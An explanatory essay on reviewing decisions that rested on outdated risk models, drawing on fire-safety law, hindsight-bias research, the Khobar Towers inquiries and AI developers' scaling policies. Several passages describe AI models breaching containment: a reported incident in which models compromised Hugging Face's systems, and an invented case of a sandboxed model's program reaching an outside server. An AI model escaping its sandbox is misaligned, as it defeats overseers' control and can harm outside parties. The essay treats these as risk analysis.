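# Reviewing past decisions that rested on an outdated risk model

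## What is a post-decision review, and when is a risk model outdated?

A post-decision review is an examination of what the people who made a past decision assumed, what they knew, and what should change now. Organisations need one most when they approved something based on a risk model that has since become outdated.

In an invented example, an assessor approved a building's fire plan in 2015. The plan was for four floors of offices, with about 200 people, all awake and most of them familiar with the stairs, and little to burn except furniture and paper. In 2022 the owner let the building to a distribution firm, which filled it with pallets of packaged goods. There has been no fire, and nobody has withdrawn the plan. The signed copy still hangs by the lifts, and the staff still test the alarm every month, as it requires.

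In England and Wales, Article 9 (*Risk assessment*) of *The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005* requires the person responsible for a building to review its fire risk assessment regularly, and particularly if there is reason to suspect that it is no longer valid or if the matters it covers have changed significantly. Nobody has to prove the assessment wrong first. Cheshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Fire risk assessment* presents the same duty as a question, followed by a second question about whether the fire safety measures are still adequate after the review. The second is easy to skip, since an owner could correct the assessment without changing the sprinklers.

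### The terms

A risk model is the account of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, on which a decision rests. For the offices, the model was roughly that a fire would start in a kitchen or a socket and grow slowly, and everyone would be outside within a few minutes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term more technically, for the risk factors that an assessor has to rate and the relationships among them. NIST also wants assessors to write down their assumptions about threat sources, threat events and vulnerabilities, so that other people can repeat the assessment and see how the first assessor reached the answer. That reason, given in guidance that ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology* reproduces, applies well outside computer security.

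The threat model is the part of a risk model that covers who or what could cause harm, with what abilities and by what routes. The office assessor considered an electrical fault and a careless cook, but perhaps not an arsonist. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic uses the term for the specific ways its AI models might pose threats, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

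A key assumption is one whose failure would change the decision. Most assumptions in a plan are not key. If the assessor counted on 200 occupants and there were 210, the plan still stands. It no longer stands if she counted on very little fuel and the building now holds several hundred tonnes of packaging. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar has planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan's success rests on them) and vulnerable (plausible events could break them), then choose signposts that would warn of a break. RAND, which published the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to an assumption that leaders did not expect to fail or had "forgotten" they were making (*Assumption-Based Planning*, 2002). This is a planner's generalisation, not a measured rate, but "forgotten" fits the warehouse, where people stopped thinking of office use as an assumption without ever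 deciding that it no longer mattered.

A sign-off is the recorded approval to deploy, test or keep using a system at a stated level of risk. It may rest on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to argue about in advance.

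A risk model lists dangers, and a safety case is an argument that those dangers have been dealt with. If the list is out of date, the argument's conclusion can be false even when the reasoning is flawless.

### Three faults that need different remedies

A risk model is outdated when it no longer fits the world, the system or the evidence, whether or not anyone has noticed. Age alone does not make a model outdated. A ten-year-old fire plan for an unchanged office may still be good, while a three-week-old judgement about an AI model may be outdated if the model has since gained access to new tools. A mismatch can arise in three different ways.

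The risk model may have been wrong from the start. Suppose the assessor assumed that the stairwell doors would hold back a fire for 60 minutes, but they were certified for only 30, and the supplier's certificate was in the building's own files. Replacing the doors fixes this building, but it is more valuable to fix the method by finding out why nobody checked the file and which other buildings the same assessor approved on the same assumption. More frequent reviews would do little good if each reviewer copied the 60-minute figure from the last report.

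A risk model can also be right at first and become outdated later, as this one did when the pallets arrived. Retraining the assessor would be pointless, since her work in 2015 was sound. The owner needed a link between the lease and the fire plan, so that a change of use would force somebody to look at the plan again. The remedy is a reopening trigger, which is an event, date or measurement, named in advance, that obliges an organisation to review a sign-off. Dewar's signposts serve much the same purpose.

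The remaining possibility is that the risk model left out something nobody could have known at the time. Suppose the wall panels give off a poisonous gas at high temperatures, and no laboratory had discovered this by 2015. More diligence would not have helped the assessor, and she could hardly have named a trigger for a hazard no one had conceived of. Once the discovery is public, the owner and everyone else with the same panels have to revise their plans. For future approvals, the useful precautions are general ones, such as a margin of safety, a limit on how many people a single mistake can affect, and the ability to withdraw an approval quickly.

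Managers who mistake an expired risk model for a careless one discipline a competent analyst and leave the gap in their own procedures open. If they treat a careless error as unforeseeable, they excuse a mistake that is probably in other files too. An organisation that punishes assessors for missing hazards they could not have foreseen will soon receive assessments that list every conceivable hazard without ranking them.

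In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a risk model was wrong from the start or became outdated, and AI makes this harder. Developers learn what an AI model can do mainly by testing it, and the tests keep improving. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better techniques for drawing out those abilities, or better software around the model, may reveal more later. For example, testers might find a dangerous ability in September that the March tests missed, even though nobody has altered the model. A risk model based on the March tests could then be described as either wrong from the start or outdated.

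Whether an assumption was wrong from the start or became outdated depends on what the approvers wrote down. If better tools later enabled a model to do X, then "This model cannot do X" was already false in March, whereas "This model cannot do X with the tools available in March" was true and became outdated when the better tools arrived. Approvers who date an assumption and state its conditions make it far easier for reviewers to tell which happened, and they give colleagues specific conditions to monitor.

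### Two decisions that reviews often merge

The assessor made one decision about the building in 2015. The owner made another in 2022 by letting the plan stand, without a meeting or a document. This was a continuation decision, which is a choice, explicit or by default, to keep a sign-off in force after new evidence has arrived. Different people made the two decisions with different facts available to them, so a fair reviewer has to judge the decisions separately.

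Approving a plan and continuing to use it are separate decisions, and one can be sound when the other is not. In the warehouse, the assessor was right to approve the fire plan, but the owner was wrong to keep it. By contrast, if an engineer had tested the stairwell doors in 2018 and found that they did last 60 minutes, the owner would have been right to keep a plan that the assessor had been careless to approve. A reviewer who asks only whether the fire plan was a good decision will misjudge one of these cases and may blame the assessor for missing facts that only the owner could have had. The reviewer could just as easily use the assessor's approval, which was proper when given, to excuse an owner who ignored the pallets.

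Ignorance of a hazard can excuse only the decisions someone made before learning of it. Nobody could have known about the hazard in the wall panels at the sign-off, but once the owner learns of the laboratory's result, keeping the plan in force is a decision made with that knowledge.

It is easy to confuse whether a decision was reasonable when it was made with whether it should stand now, as a clause in Anthropic's policy shows. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports assessing the risks from its models, and it sometimes puts a model into internal use between reports. For those decisions that would otherwise escape review, it undertakes to discuss how it made them and whether they "appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". A reviewer could correctly answer yes because the decision was reasonable given what Anthropic knew at the time, or no because the company should stop given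 what it knows now. The clause would be stronger if it required separate answers to the two questions.

Decisions to continue by default are harder to review than explicit ones, because they leave no record. OpenAI made explicit decisions in the summer of 2026, after its models had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then reviewed the workloads one by one and kept each paused until someone had judged it safe to resume, so a later reviewer has a set of decisions to examine.

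### What a post-decision review is not

Several other kinds of inquiry look at the same files and answer different questions. The warehouse shows how much each of them would catch.

| Inquiry | Question | Likely result in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation | What happened, and why? | None, because there has been no fire |
| Audit | Did people follow the rules? | A pass, if the auditor checks only the rules in the plan |
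| Scheduled reassessment | Is it still safe? | The pallets come to light, but perhaps not the reason why the plan outlived the offices |
| Post-decision review | What did people assume and know, and what should change now? | The plan depended on office use, and nobody had tied it to the lease |

AI developers already run versions of the first three. OpenAI has response teams that determine the root cause, scope and impact of a safety incident, and may then hold a retrospective if one is needed to record lessons. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The policy limits that review to procedural compliance and excludes substantive outcomes, so a company could pass with an outdated risk model if it had completed the required documents on time. For scheduled reassessment, Anthropic commits to a Risk Report every three to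 six months, and OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models.

Each of these inquiries can produce evidence for the others, and the same people may carry out several of them. For example, if an investigator finds that an attacker used an unexpected route, that is evidence about the threat model, and someone then has to check which other sign-offs relied on that model. Armies use a similar process, the after-action review, in which participants compare what they planned with what happened and ask why the two differed. But a post-decision review doesn't need an incident to trigger it, and in the warehouse example it would be most useful before the fire.

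### How an AI developer approves a model

A developer of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) first runs capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do particular dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Staff compare the results with thresholds set beforehand and choose safeguards to match, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, restricting access, and protecting it from theft. They then judge the risk that remains, and senior people approve or refuse the next step.

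At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models.

The written justification is the most useful document for a later reviewer. In it, OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions come close to a list of key assumptions, written by the people best placed to know them. But they include only what those people could foresee, and the evaluations behind the justification have gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon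 models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed and that appeared in limited internal use of a long-running model.

Approval comes in stages, each with its own scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) and external deployment. Even a release can be limited. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that only a small group of vetted customers received that model at first. A risk model that assumes the users are vetted security researchers does not justify opening the same system to the public.

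The rules for approval change too. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. A reviewer has to judge each decision, whether a sign-off from 2024 or a continuation decision, by the version in force when the company made it.

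Testing also needs approval, because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone releases it. The usual precaution is to run untrusted code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, networks and other systems the code can reach. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes for code that its models write, and it designed further network controls so that a single breach would not open a path to the internet.

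Approval to test a model usually depends partly on the assumption that the sandbox is strong enough to contain it. That assumption is especially fragile for models that are good at hacking, because sandboxes are mostly software. Cyber evaluations measure how well a model breaks into software, so a higher score gives testers less reason to trust the sandbox. An approval that was sound for one generation of models can therefore be outdated for the next, even if the sandbox has not changed.

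## How can a reviewer tell a bad decision from a bad outcome?

Reviewers usually know how a decision turned out before they open the file, which makes it hard to judge the decision fairly. In decision analysis, a field that the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard named in the 1960s, a decision is sound if it fits the information, options and aims that the person had at the time. Chance and other people's choices also affect the outcome, so a sound decision can end badly and a poor one can end well.

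The ex ante standard applies this idea to reviews by judging a decision on what people knew, or could reasonably have found out, when they made it. Suppose a fire would cost a building's owner £10 million, the evidence puts the chance of a fire at 1% over the lease, and sprinklers that would prevent the loss cost £400,000. The expected loss is 1% of £10 million, or £100,000, so an owner who cared only about money would be right to refuse the sprinklers. About one such owner in a hundred will lose £10 million. That owner reasoned as the other 99 did, and a reviewer who calls the refusal reckless because of the fire is treating a 1% chance as a certainty. The reviewer could still fairly ask where the 1% estimate came from.

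The office building and its fire plan can supply an example of each combination.

| | Ended well | Ended badly |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | The assessor approves the plan for offices, and everyone walks out of a small kitchen fire | The assessor approves the same plan, and people die from a gas that nobody knew the wall panels could give off |
| Poor decision | The assessor assumes the doors will last 60 minutes without reading the certificate, and no fire ever starts | The owner keeps the office plan for a building full of pallets, and a fire traps the staff |

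Organisations rarely review poor decisions that ended well, because nothing prompts them to. Experiments on near misses suggest that a lucky escape can make people more comfortable with a risk. Sound decisions that ended badly get plenty of attention, mostly from people who already know about the deaths.

### How knowing the result distorts a review

Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how predictable a result was, so after a fire that had a 1% chance of happening, a reviewer might put the chance at about 20%. Outcome bias leads people to rate a decision as worse because it ended badly, even if they have the odds right.

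The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began the experimental work on hindsight as a doctoral student. In *Hindsight bias*, he credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which showed how hindsight led people to blame the Navy commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals that noise had hidden before the attack. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports three experiments. When he told people that an event had ended in a certain way, they rated that ending as more likely, regardless of whether it was probable or true. They also changed their minds about which facts in the description mattered, and they were largely unaware of the effect. This second change is a particular danger for reviewers, since a memo that looked minor before an accident may look central afterwards.

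*Hindsight bias*, a reference entry on the discussion site GreaterWrong, describes one experiment from this research. Students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible endings. The researchers told each of four groups that a different ending was the real one, and told a fifth group nothing about the ending. At most one group could have heard the truth, so if the groups each rated the ending they had heard as more likely, better knowledge of history could not explain it.

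Later attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results, so the evidence from the laboratory task is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts, of which one succeeded and two failed. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found the bias, with an average size of 0.60 standard deviations, a medium effect by psychologists' standards. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgements in hindsight and in foresight. Seda and colleagues (2025) preregistered their study, fixing their plan in advance, and concluded that the original experiment has low replicability.

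*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) describes an experiment that is closer to what a reviewer does. Participants judged whether a city should take precautions against a flood, in a scenario based on a real accident on the Buffalo River. The foresight group watched slides of an administrative hearing about the coming winter, and the hindsight group watched a trial after the flood. The experts gave the same testimony in both, according to Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023). Temple Law School's version of that article reports that 24% of the foresight group said the city should hire bridge tenders for the winter, while 56.9% of the hindsight group said it should have hired them.

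A majority vote would widen this gap. If five reviewers voted independently at those rates, a majority would favor the precaution about 9% of the time in foresight and 63% in hindsight. However, the two groups were also in different settings, and some of the people watching a trial may have felt sorry for the owner whose property had flooded. Sympathy can't be the whole explanation, because the hindsight participants also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood.

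Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five studies in which undergraduates read about a decision and its result. Some decisions were medical ones made by a physician or a patient, and others were gambles for money. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result added nothing to what they knew about the reasoning. They still gave higher ratings when the result was good.

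The first of those studies had only 20 participants. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it in a preregistered online study of 692 people and no longer had each participant rate both the good and the bad result. They again found outcome bias. Given these replications, outcome bias currently looks like the better established of the two errors.

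### When the result is real evidence

A reviewer shouldn't always ignore the outcome. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, points out that an outcome can be legitimate evidence of how likely the harm was or how good the decision was, and that courts handle such evidence inconsistently.

Suppose a reviewer believes that one assessor in ten is careless, and that a building has a 10% chance of a fatal fire if its assessor was careless and a 1% chance if its assessor was careful. Among 1,000 buildings, about ten of the 100 with careless assessors will have fatal fires, as will about nine of the 900 with careful assessors. A fatal fire therefore raises the chance that the assessor was careless from 10% to about 53%. That is a good reason to investigate but a poor reason to convict, because nearly half of the assessors whose buildings had fatal fires did their work properly.

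The result is useful here because the reviewer doesn't yet know how the assessor worked. Once the reviewer has seen from the file which certificates the assessor checked, the fire adds little evidence about the assessor's work, and a reviewer who keeps counting it is making the same mistake as Baron and Hershey's students. The fire might still show that the risk model was wrong, in which case somebody has to correct it whether or not anyone was at fault.

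### What helps

Warning people doesn't seem to be enough. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, a third group watched the trial and then heard the judge caution them about how hard it is to estimate the likelihood of an event after it has happened. Again, 56.9% said the city should have acted.

Hiding the result from reviewers is more promising. In the same experiment, the foresight group were in effect reviewers who did not know about the flood, and 24% of them wanted the precaution. An organisation can copy this by giving some reviewers a file that stops on the day of the decision. This works best for obscure decisions, because any reviewer would already have heard of a famous disaster. Even with an obscure decision, reviewers can guess the outcome if they know that the organisation only reviews failures, so it would help to include decisions that ended well.

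Another remedy is to have reviewers argue for outcomes that did not happen. Fischhoff found that knowing the result changes which facts seem relevant, so a reviewer who has to explain how the city could have got through the winter dry will look again at the evidence for a dry winter. But the judge's warning also sounded sensible and made no difference, so an organisation that adopts this exercise should test it by comparing the reviewers' answers with those of people who do not know the result.

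### People who stopped looking

The main objection to the ex ante standard is that it can reward ignorance. If reviewers count only what people knew, managers are safest from blame when they know little. For example, an owner who never visits the warehouse can truthfully say he didn't know about the pallets.

In November 1995, a car bomb in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, killed seven people, five of them Americans, at an office where US personnel trained the Saudi National Guard. According to the Department of Defense's *Downing Report*, an official board that examined accountability found that Americans in the country generally thought the terrorist threat was low and resisted measures that might have cast doubt on their hosts' ability to protect them. The board held no individual responsible because the assumption of a low threat was so widespread. By that reasoning, people become less accountable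 for a mistake as more of them share it.

The usual reply is that the standard already covers what people could reasonably have found out, so it includes a duty to keep the risk model current. Not looking is also a decision, and a reviewer can judge it by asking whether people had a reason to look at the time and what looking would have required. Negligence law is similar. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains that jurors are supposed to judge whether the defendant's conduct was reasonable at the time, regardless of the outcome, and careless ignorance can be unreasonable conduct.

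Deciding how much investigation is enough is much harder. Decision analysts would say an inquiry is worth making if its chance of changing the decision, multiplied by the benefit of the change, exceeds the value of the time and money it takes. Reading the certificate for the stairwell doors takes ten minutes, so even a tiny chance of finding a fault justifies it. Paying a laboratory to heat every wall panel until it is destroyed would be hard to justify without some reason to suspect the panels.

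People use their risk model to estimate the chance that an inquiry will change anything. If the model is outdated, they will probably set that chance too low and stop looking when they most need to look. A reviewer therefore has to compare their conduct with something other than their own estimate, such as written rules, specific warnings, or what others did in the same position. None of these is fully reliable. Rules lag behind events, real warnings arrive among many false ones, and colleagues may share the error, as they did in Riyadh. Japanese courts have disagreed over much the same question in the Fukushima cases.

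### Khobar Towers: the bomb they planned for

On 25 June 1996, seven months after the Riyadh attack, two men parked a fuel truck beside the northern fence of Khobar Towers, a complex in Dhahran that housed US airmen enforcing the no-fly zone over southern Iraq. The truck exploded about 80 feet from Building 131, killing 19 American service members and injuring hundreds of people.

The airmen's commander, Brigadier General Terryl Schwalier, had expected any bomb at the fence to be no larger than the one in Riyadh. Investigators later disagreed about how much larger the actual bomb was.

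| Bomb or estimate | Pounds of TNT equivalent | Multiple of 250 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Riyadh, 1995, the baseline for Khobar Towers | 200 to 250 | about 1 |
| Ceiling that US intelligence staff in Riyadh had in mind | 1,000 | 4 |
| Khobar Towers, Downing's most likely figure | 5,000 | 20 |
| Beirut barracks, 1983 | over 12,000 | over 48 |
| Khobar Towers, best estimate of the Defense Special Weapons Agency | 23,000 | 92 |

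The higher estimate for Khobar Towers has better support. General Wayne Downing, who led the first inquiry, based his lower estimate partly on the survival of an airman 80 feet from the blast and on leaves still on nearby trees. The weapons agency compared the crater with craters from test explosions and said that 5,000 pounds of any known conventional explosive could not have made such a hole. The size mattered to the question of blame because a larger bomb made a better excuse. The Spokesman-Review reported that William Perry, then the Defense Secretary, described the bomb as beyond the known abilities of terrorists in Saudi Arabia and said it had overwhelmed reasonable security.

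How surprising the bomb was depends on which earlier bomb it is compared with. It was about 90 times as large as the one in Riyadh, but less than twice as large as the truck bomb that had killed 241 US servicemen in Beirut 13 years before. The commanders in Saudi Arabia knew about the Beirut bombing but set it aside because it was long ago and seemed to have a political motive that did not apply to them.

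### Why three sets of reviewers disagreed about the commander

Downing concluded in August 1996 that Schwalier had not adequately protected his forces, and that his superiors had given him too little guidance and support. His strongest argument holds even if nobody could have predicted a giant bomb. One of his experts calculated that even a 200-pound bomb at that distance would have killed five to 11 people with flying glass. A security survey in January 1996 had recommended shatter-resistant window film, starting with Buildings 133 and 131 if money was short. Schwalier postponed the film to a later budget, although headquarters had never refused him money for security. The British contingent at Khobar Towers had installed a central fire alarm and practised evacuation every month, which showed that more was possible in the same compound under the same threat.

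The Air Force then did two reviews of its own and cleared Schwalier both times. Lieutenant General James Record, in the U.S. Air Force's *Comments Regarding the Downing Report Relating to Accountability*, objected that Downing had used the wrong test. The legal question was whether Schwalier had shown the care of a reasonably prudent person in the same circumstances, and a prudent person's precautions can still prove inadequate. For example, Downing had called one security agent's message "prophetic" because it recommended clearing the building if a truck parked by the fence and its driver fled. Record replied that it looked prophetic only in hindsight. At the time, it described a risk that Schwalier already knew about and had put sentries on the roof to watch for. They spotted the truck and began an evacuation at once.

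Record also responded to the criticism about the glass. The weapons agency had estimated that a 200-pound bomb would probably kill between one and five people. The State Department had refused a request for film on some of the embassy's buildings because it did not think the threat was high enough. Film would not have saved any of the 18 people the actual bomb killed in Building 131, though it might have saved the one who died in Building 133.

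The second Air Force review, by Generals Richard Swope and Bryan Hawley, dealt more fully with the size of the bomb. In the U.S. Air Force's *Personal Accountability*, they found no objective standard for judging a commander's estimate, so they compared Schwalier's with those of others who had seen the same intelligence. Commanders above and below him, diplomats and intelligence staff had all expected something like the Riyadh bomb. Nobody had confirmed the one report of a large quantity of explosives entering the region, and the period it warned about had passed quietly. Schwalier had also carried out 36 of the survey's 39 recommendations, and the U.S. consul general in Dhahran thought he had almost overreacted.

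This is a strong defence of the estimate, but it has the same weakness as the finding on Riyadh, since comparing a person with his colleagues clears everyone if they all made the same mistake. The generals were more lenient about the window film than their evidence warranted. They accepted that Schwalier had deferred it partly because it was estimated to cost $4 million, but the plan he put it in set aside only $50,000, for the year 2000.

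Perry's successor, William Cohen, gave the final judgment in July 1997 in *Personal Accountability for Force Protection at Khobar Towers*. He said that several of Downing's conclusions were overstated and that the Air Force's reviews were not thorough or critical enough. He accepted that nobody had anticipated such a large bomb. But he argued that Schwalier, who had recognised the danger of a bomb at the fence, needed a workable plan for getting people to safety "regardless of the anticipated size".

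According to Cohen, to sound the main alarm the sentries had to call one control room, which called another, which had to ask Schwalier for permission. The sentries were still waiting for permission when the bomb exploded. People indoors could not make out announcements over the loudspeakers. The sentries knocked on doors instead, and in about four minutes they had alerted only the top three of eight floors. Nobody had decided whether the residents should go outside or take cover, and the residents had never held an evacuation drill, although the rules required them to practise.

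The reviewers even disagreed about how long an evacuation took. Schwalier believed that his staff could empty a building in five minutes, and Record accepted that earlier evacuations had been that fast. Swope and Hawley found that they had taken 10 to 15 minutes. Schwalier's staff also counted on perhaps 10 to 15 minutes of warning, because the vehicle in Riyadh had stood for 20 to 30 minutes before it exploded. They had therefore used a single attack to estimate both the size of the bomb and the time to escape. Even if they were right about the warning, evacuations as slow as Swope and Hawley found would have left almost no margin.

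Cohen removed Schwalier from the list for promotion to major general and took no action against his superiors. He said he was looking for the judgement, awareness and resourcefulness he would expect in an officer at that rank. This is a higher standard than ordinary prudence, so Record and Cohen could both be right even if Schwalier met only Record's standard. Downing's test of whether the protection was adequate is the hardest to apply fairly after a disaster, because 19 deaths make almost any protection look inadequate.

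Schwalier's defenders had a reasonable case against Cohen too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow of Khobar Towers* credited Schwalier with 130 security improvements in a year. Cohen knew which weaknesses had mattered that night, and if the bombers had driven through the gate, he would probably have written about barriers rather than alarms. He admitted that nobody could tell whether better alarms and drills would have saved lives. Many people from the top floors survived because they were still in the interior stairwells when the bomb went off, and a faster evacuation might have put them outside, next to the truck.

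Under the ex ante standard, it is fair to criticize Schwalier for the missing drills, but mostly not for underestimating the bomb's size. To predict a 20,000-pound bomb, he would have had to reject the view of almost everyone he could have consulted. He could have learned that a building took longer than five minutes to empty by timing a drill, which the rules already required, or by using the timings from evacuations his staff had carried out that spring after finding suspicious packages. The Saudi authorities' dislike of exercises was his one real obstacle, and his staff apparently cancelled an exercise because of it, but it doesn't explain why nobody used the timings they had.

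If Schwalier's estimate was reasonable because everyone shared it, then everyone else's security plans had the same flaw. Swope and Hawley wrote that senior commanders would probably have judged the site indefensible if they had expected 20,000 pounds at the fence. The expected size of a bomb was therefore a key assumption in the decision to house airmen there at all, and reviewers needed to check every other base that relied on it, whatever they concluded about Schwalier. Downing's team visited 36 sites across the region and found that US forces in Saudi Arabia were still vulnerable.

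## How much does one false assumption change the risk that was accepted?

The planners who expected another bomb the size of the one in Riyadh accepted more risk than they recorded. A reviewer can estimate the extra risk from the chance that an assumption was false and the chance of harm if it was false.

### The formula

An expert's estimate of the chance of a disaster is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) about very unlikely disasters with very high stakes, but it applies equally to a sign-off that rests on a key assumption.

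Harm can happen while the assumption holds or while it fails. These cases never overlap and nothing falls outside them, so the total risk is the sum of the two. Each case contributes the chance of harm in that case multiplied by the chance that the case is the real one:

Total risk = P(harm if the assumption holds) × P(it holds) + P(harm if it fails) × P(it fails)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the calculation to cut the stated risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

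Some stated risks are far smaller than that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster at less than 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. The paper objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is much greater than the estimated risk.

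An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated. But an estimate of one in a billion has far more scope to rise than to fall, so allowing for error raises very small estimates. The correction matters less for larger estimates. Ord and colleagues note that it might only change 10% to 10.001%.

### A sandbox that might leak

In another invented example, an AI developer approves a month of hacking tests on a new AI model and can renew the approval each month. The key assumption is that the model cannot escape its sandbox. If that is true, the chance of serious harm to an outside company is 0.01% a month, mostly because an employee might move a dangerous file by mistake. If it is false, the chance rises to 2% a month. It isn't higher because staff would probably stop an escape before it did much damage. The developer accepts a risk of up to 0.05% a month, and the approvers put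 the chance that the assumption is false at 1%.

The first term is 0.01% × 99%, or 0.0099%, and the second is 2% × 1%, or 0.02%. The total is about 0.03%, so the sign-off passes. Two-thirds of that risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false, which the approvers gave a 1% chance. The sign-off would fail if they put that chance above about 2%.

During the first month, staff discover that a program written by the AI model has connected to an outside server. It did no damage. The approvers had estimated a 30% chance of such a near miss in a month if the model could get out. They had estimated a 1% chance if it could not, because staff occasionally misconfigure the network.

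Bayes' rule, which also gave the earlier 53% figure for careless assessors, lets us use these estimates to calculate the probability that the assumption is false after a near miss. Among 10,000 sign-offs like this one, 100 would rest on a false assumption, and 30 of those would have a near miss. Of the other 9,900, 99 would have one. That makes 129 near misses, of which 30, or about 23%, involve a false assumption. The risk for the next month is therefore 0.01% × 77% plus 2% × 23%, or about 0.47%, which is more than nine times the limit.

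The sign-off was defensible under the ex ante standard, but continuing on the same terms would not be. There is still a 77% chance that the connection was a network mistake, but those terms are acceptable only if the chance that the sandbox leaks is at most 2%.

The developer could bring the risk back under the limit by adding protections that cut the chance of harm after an escape from 2% to about 0.18%, or by testing the sandbox again. If a sound sandbox always passes the new test, a clean result would be enough as long as the test catches at least 93% of leaky ones. A test that catches only half of them would leave the risk at about 0.27% even after a clean result, so the managers should ask how good the test is before they rely on it.

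Earlier months without a near miss are evidence that the sandbox works. If there had been five such months before the connection, the chance of a false assumption would have fallen from 1% to about 0.2%, and the near miss would have raised it to only about 5%. The risk would still be 0.11%, more than twice the limit. However, those months are much weaker evidence if the developer has since put a more capable model into the same sandbox.

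### How far the verdict depends on the inputs

Each row of this table changes one input and leaves the others alone. The limit is 0.05% throughout.

| Change | Risk at sign-off | Chance of a false assumption after the near miss | Risk after the near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030% | 23% | 0.47% |
| No harm at all if the assumption holds | 0.020% | 23% | 0.47% |
| 3% initial chance that the assumption is false | 0.070% | 48% | 0.97% |
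| 0.1% initial chance that it is false | 0.012% | 2.9% | 0.068% |
| Near miss 10% likely even if the assumption is true | 0.030% | 2.9% | 0.069% |
| Near miss 20% likely even if the assumption is true | 0.030% | 1.5% | 0.040% |
| 0.1% chance of harm if the assumption is false | 0.011% | 23% | 0.031% |

After the near miss, the risk if everything goes to plan makes almost no difference, although analysts probably worked hardest on that figure. Reducing it to zero lowers the overall risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. The decision depends much more on how bad a failure would be and how often near misses happen when nothing is wrong. If network faults are so common at this company that a sound sandbox would produce a stray connection in one month out of five, the connection is weak evidence of a faulty sandbox and the developer can carry on.

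The approvers could have known most of these inputs more accurately. For example, they could have counted past network mistakes instead of estimating the 1%.

The example also favors the sign-off by including only one key assumption. Suppose there were three, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, and any false assumption would raise the chance of harm to 2%. The chance that at least one is false would be almost 3%, and the overall risk would be about 0.07%, which would have been over the limit at the time of sign-off. Approvers who consider each assumption separately could find every one acceptable and miss that together they push the risk over the limit.

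A second safeguard helps if it would still work when the first one fails. Ord and colleagues describe an analysis of black holes at the collider that used three arguments in this way. Any black holes would decay, they could not become dangerous even if they did not decay, and old stars would not have survived if they could. A critic would have to refute all three arguments. Two software sandboxes offer less protection than this if the same hacking technique gets through both.

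### What if the 1% is a guess?

One objection is that the approvers made up the 1%, so a calculation that starts from it may only make a hunch look scientific.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that rough estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. That is a fair reason to use a guess, but it doesn't make the guess any better. A reviewer can often avoid the problem by calculating the break-even value, which is the chance of a false assumption at which the risk exactly reaches the limit:

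Break-even chance = (limit − harm if it holds) ÷ (harm if it fails − harm if it holds)

The sign-off passes as long as the chance that the assumption is false stays below 0.04% divided by 1.99%, or about 2%. The reviewer doesn't have to know whether the true figure is 0.5% or 1.5%, because both are below that limit. They only have to judge whether more than one in 50 assumptions like this turn out to be false, which people can argue about with evidence.

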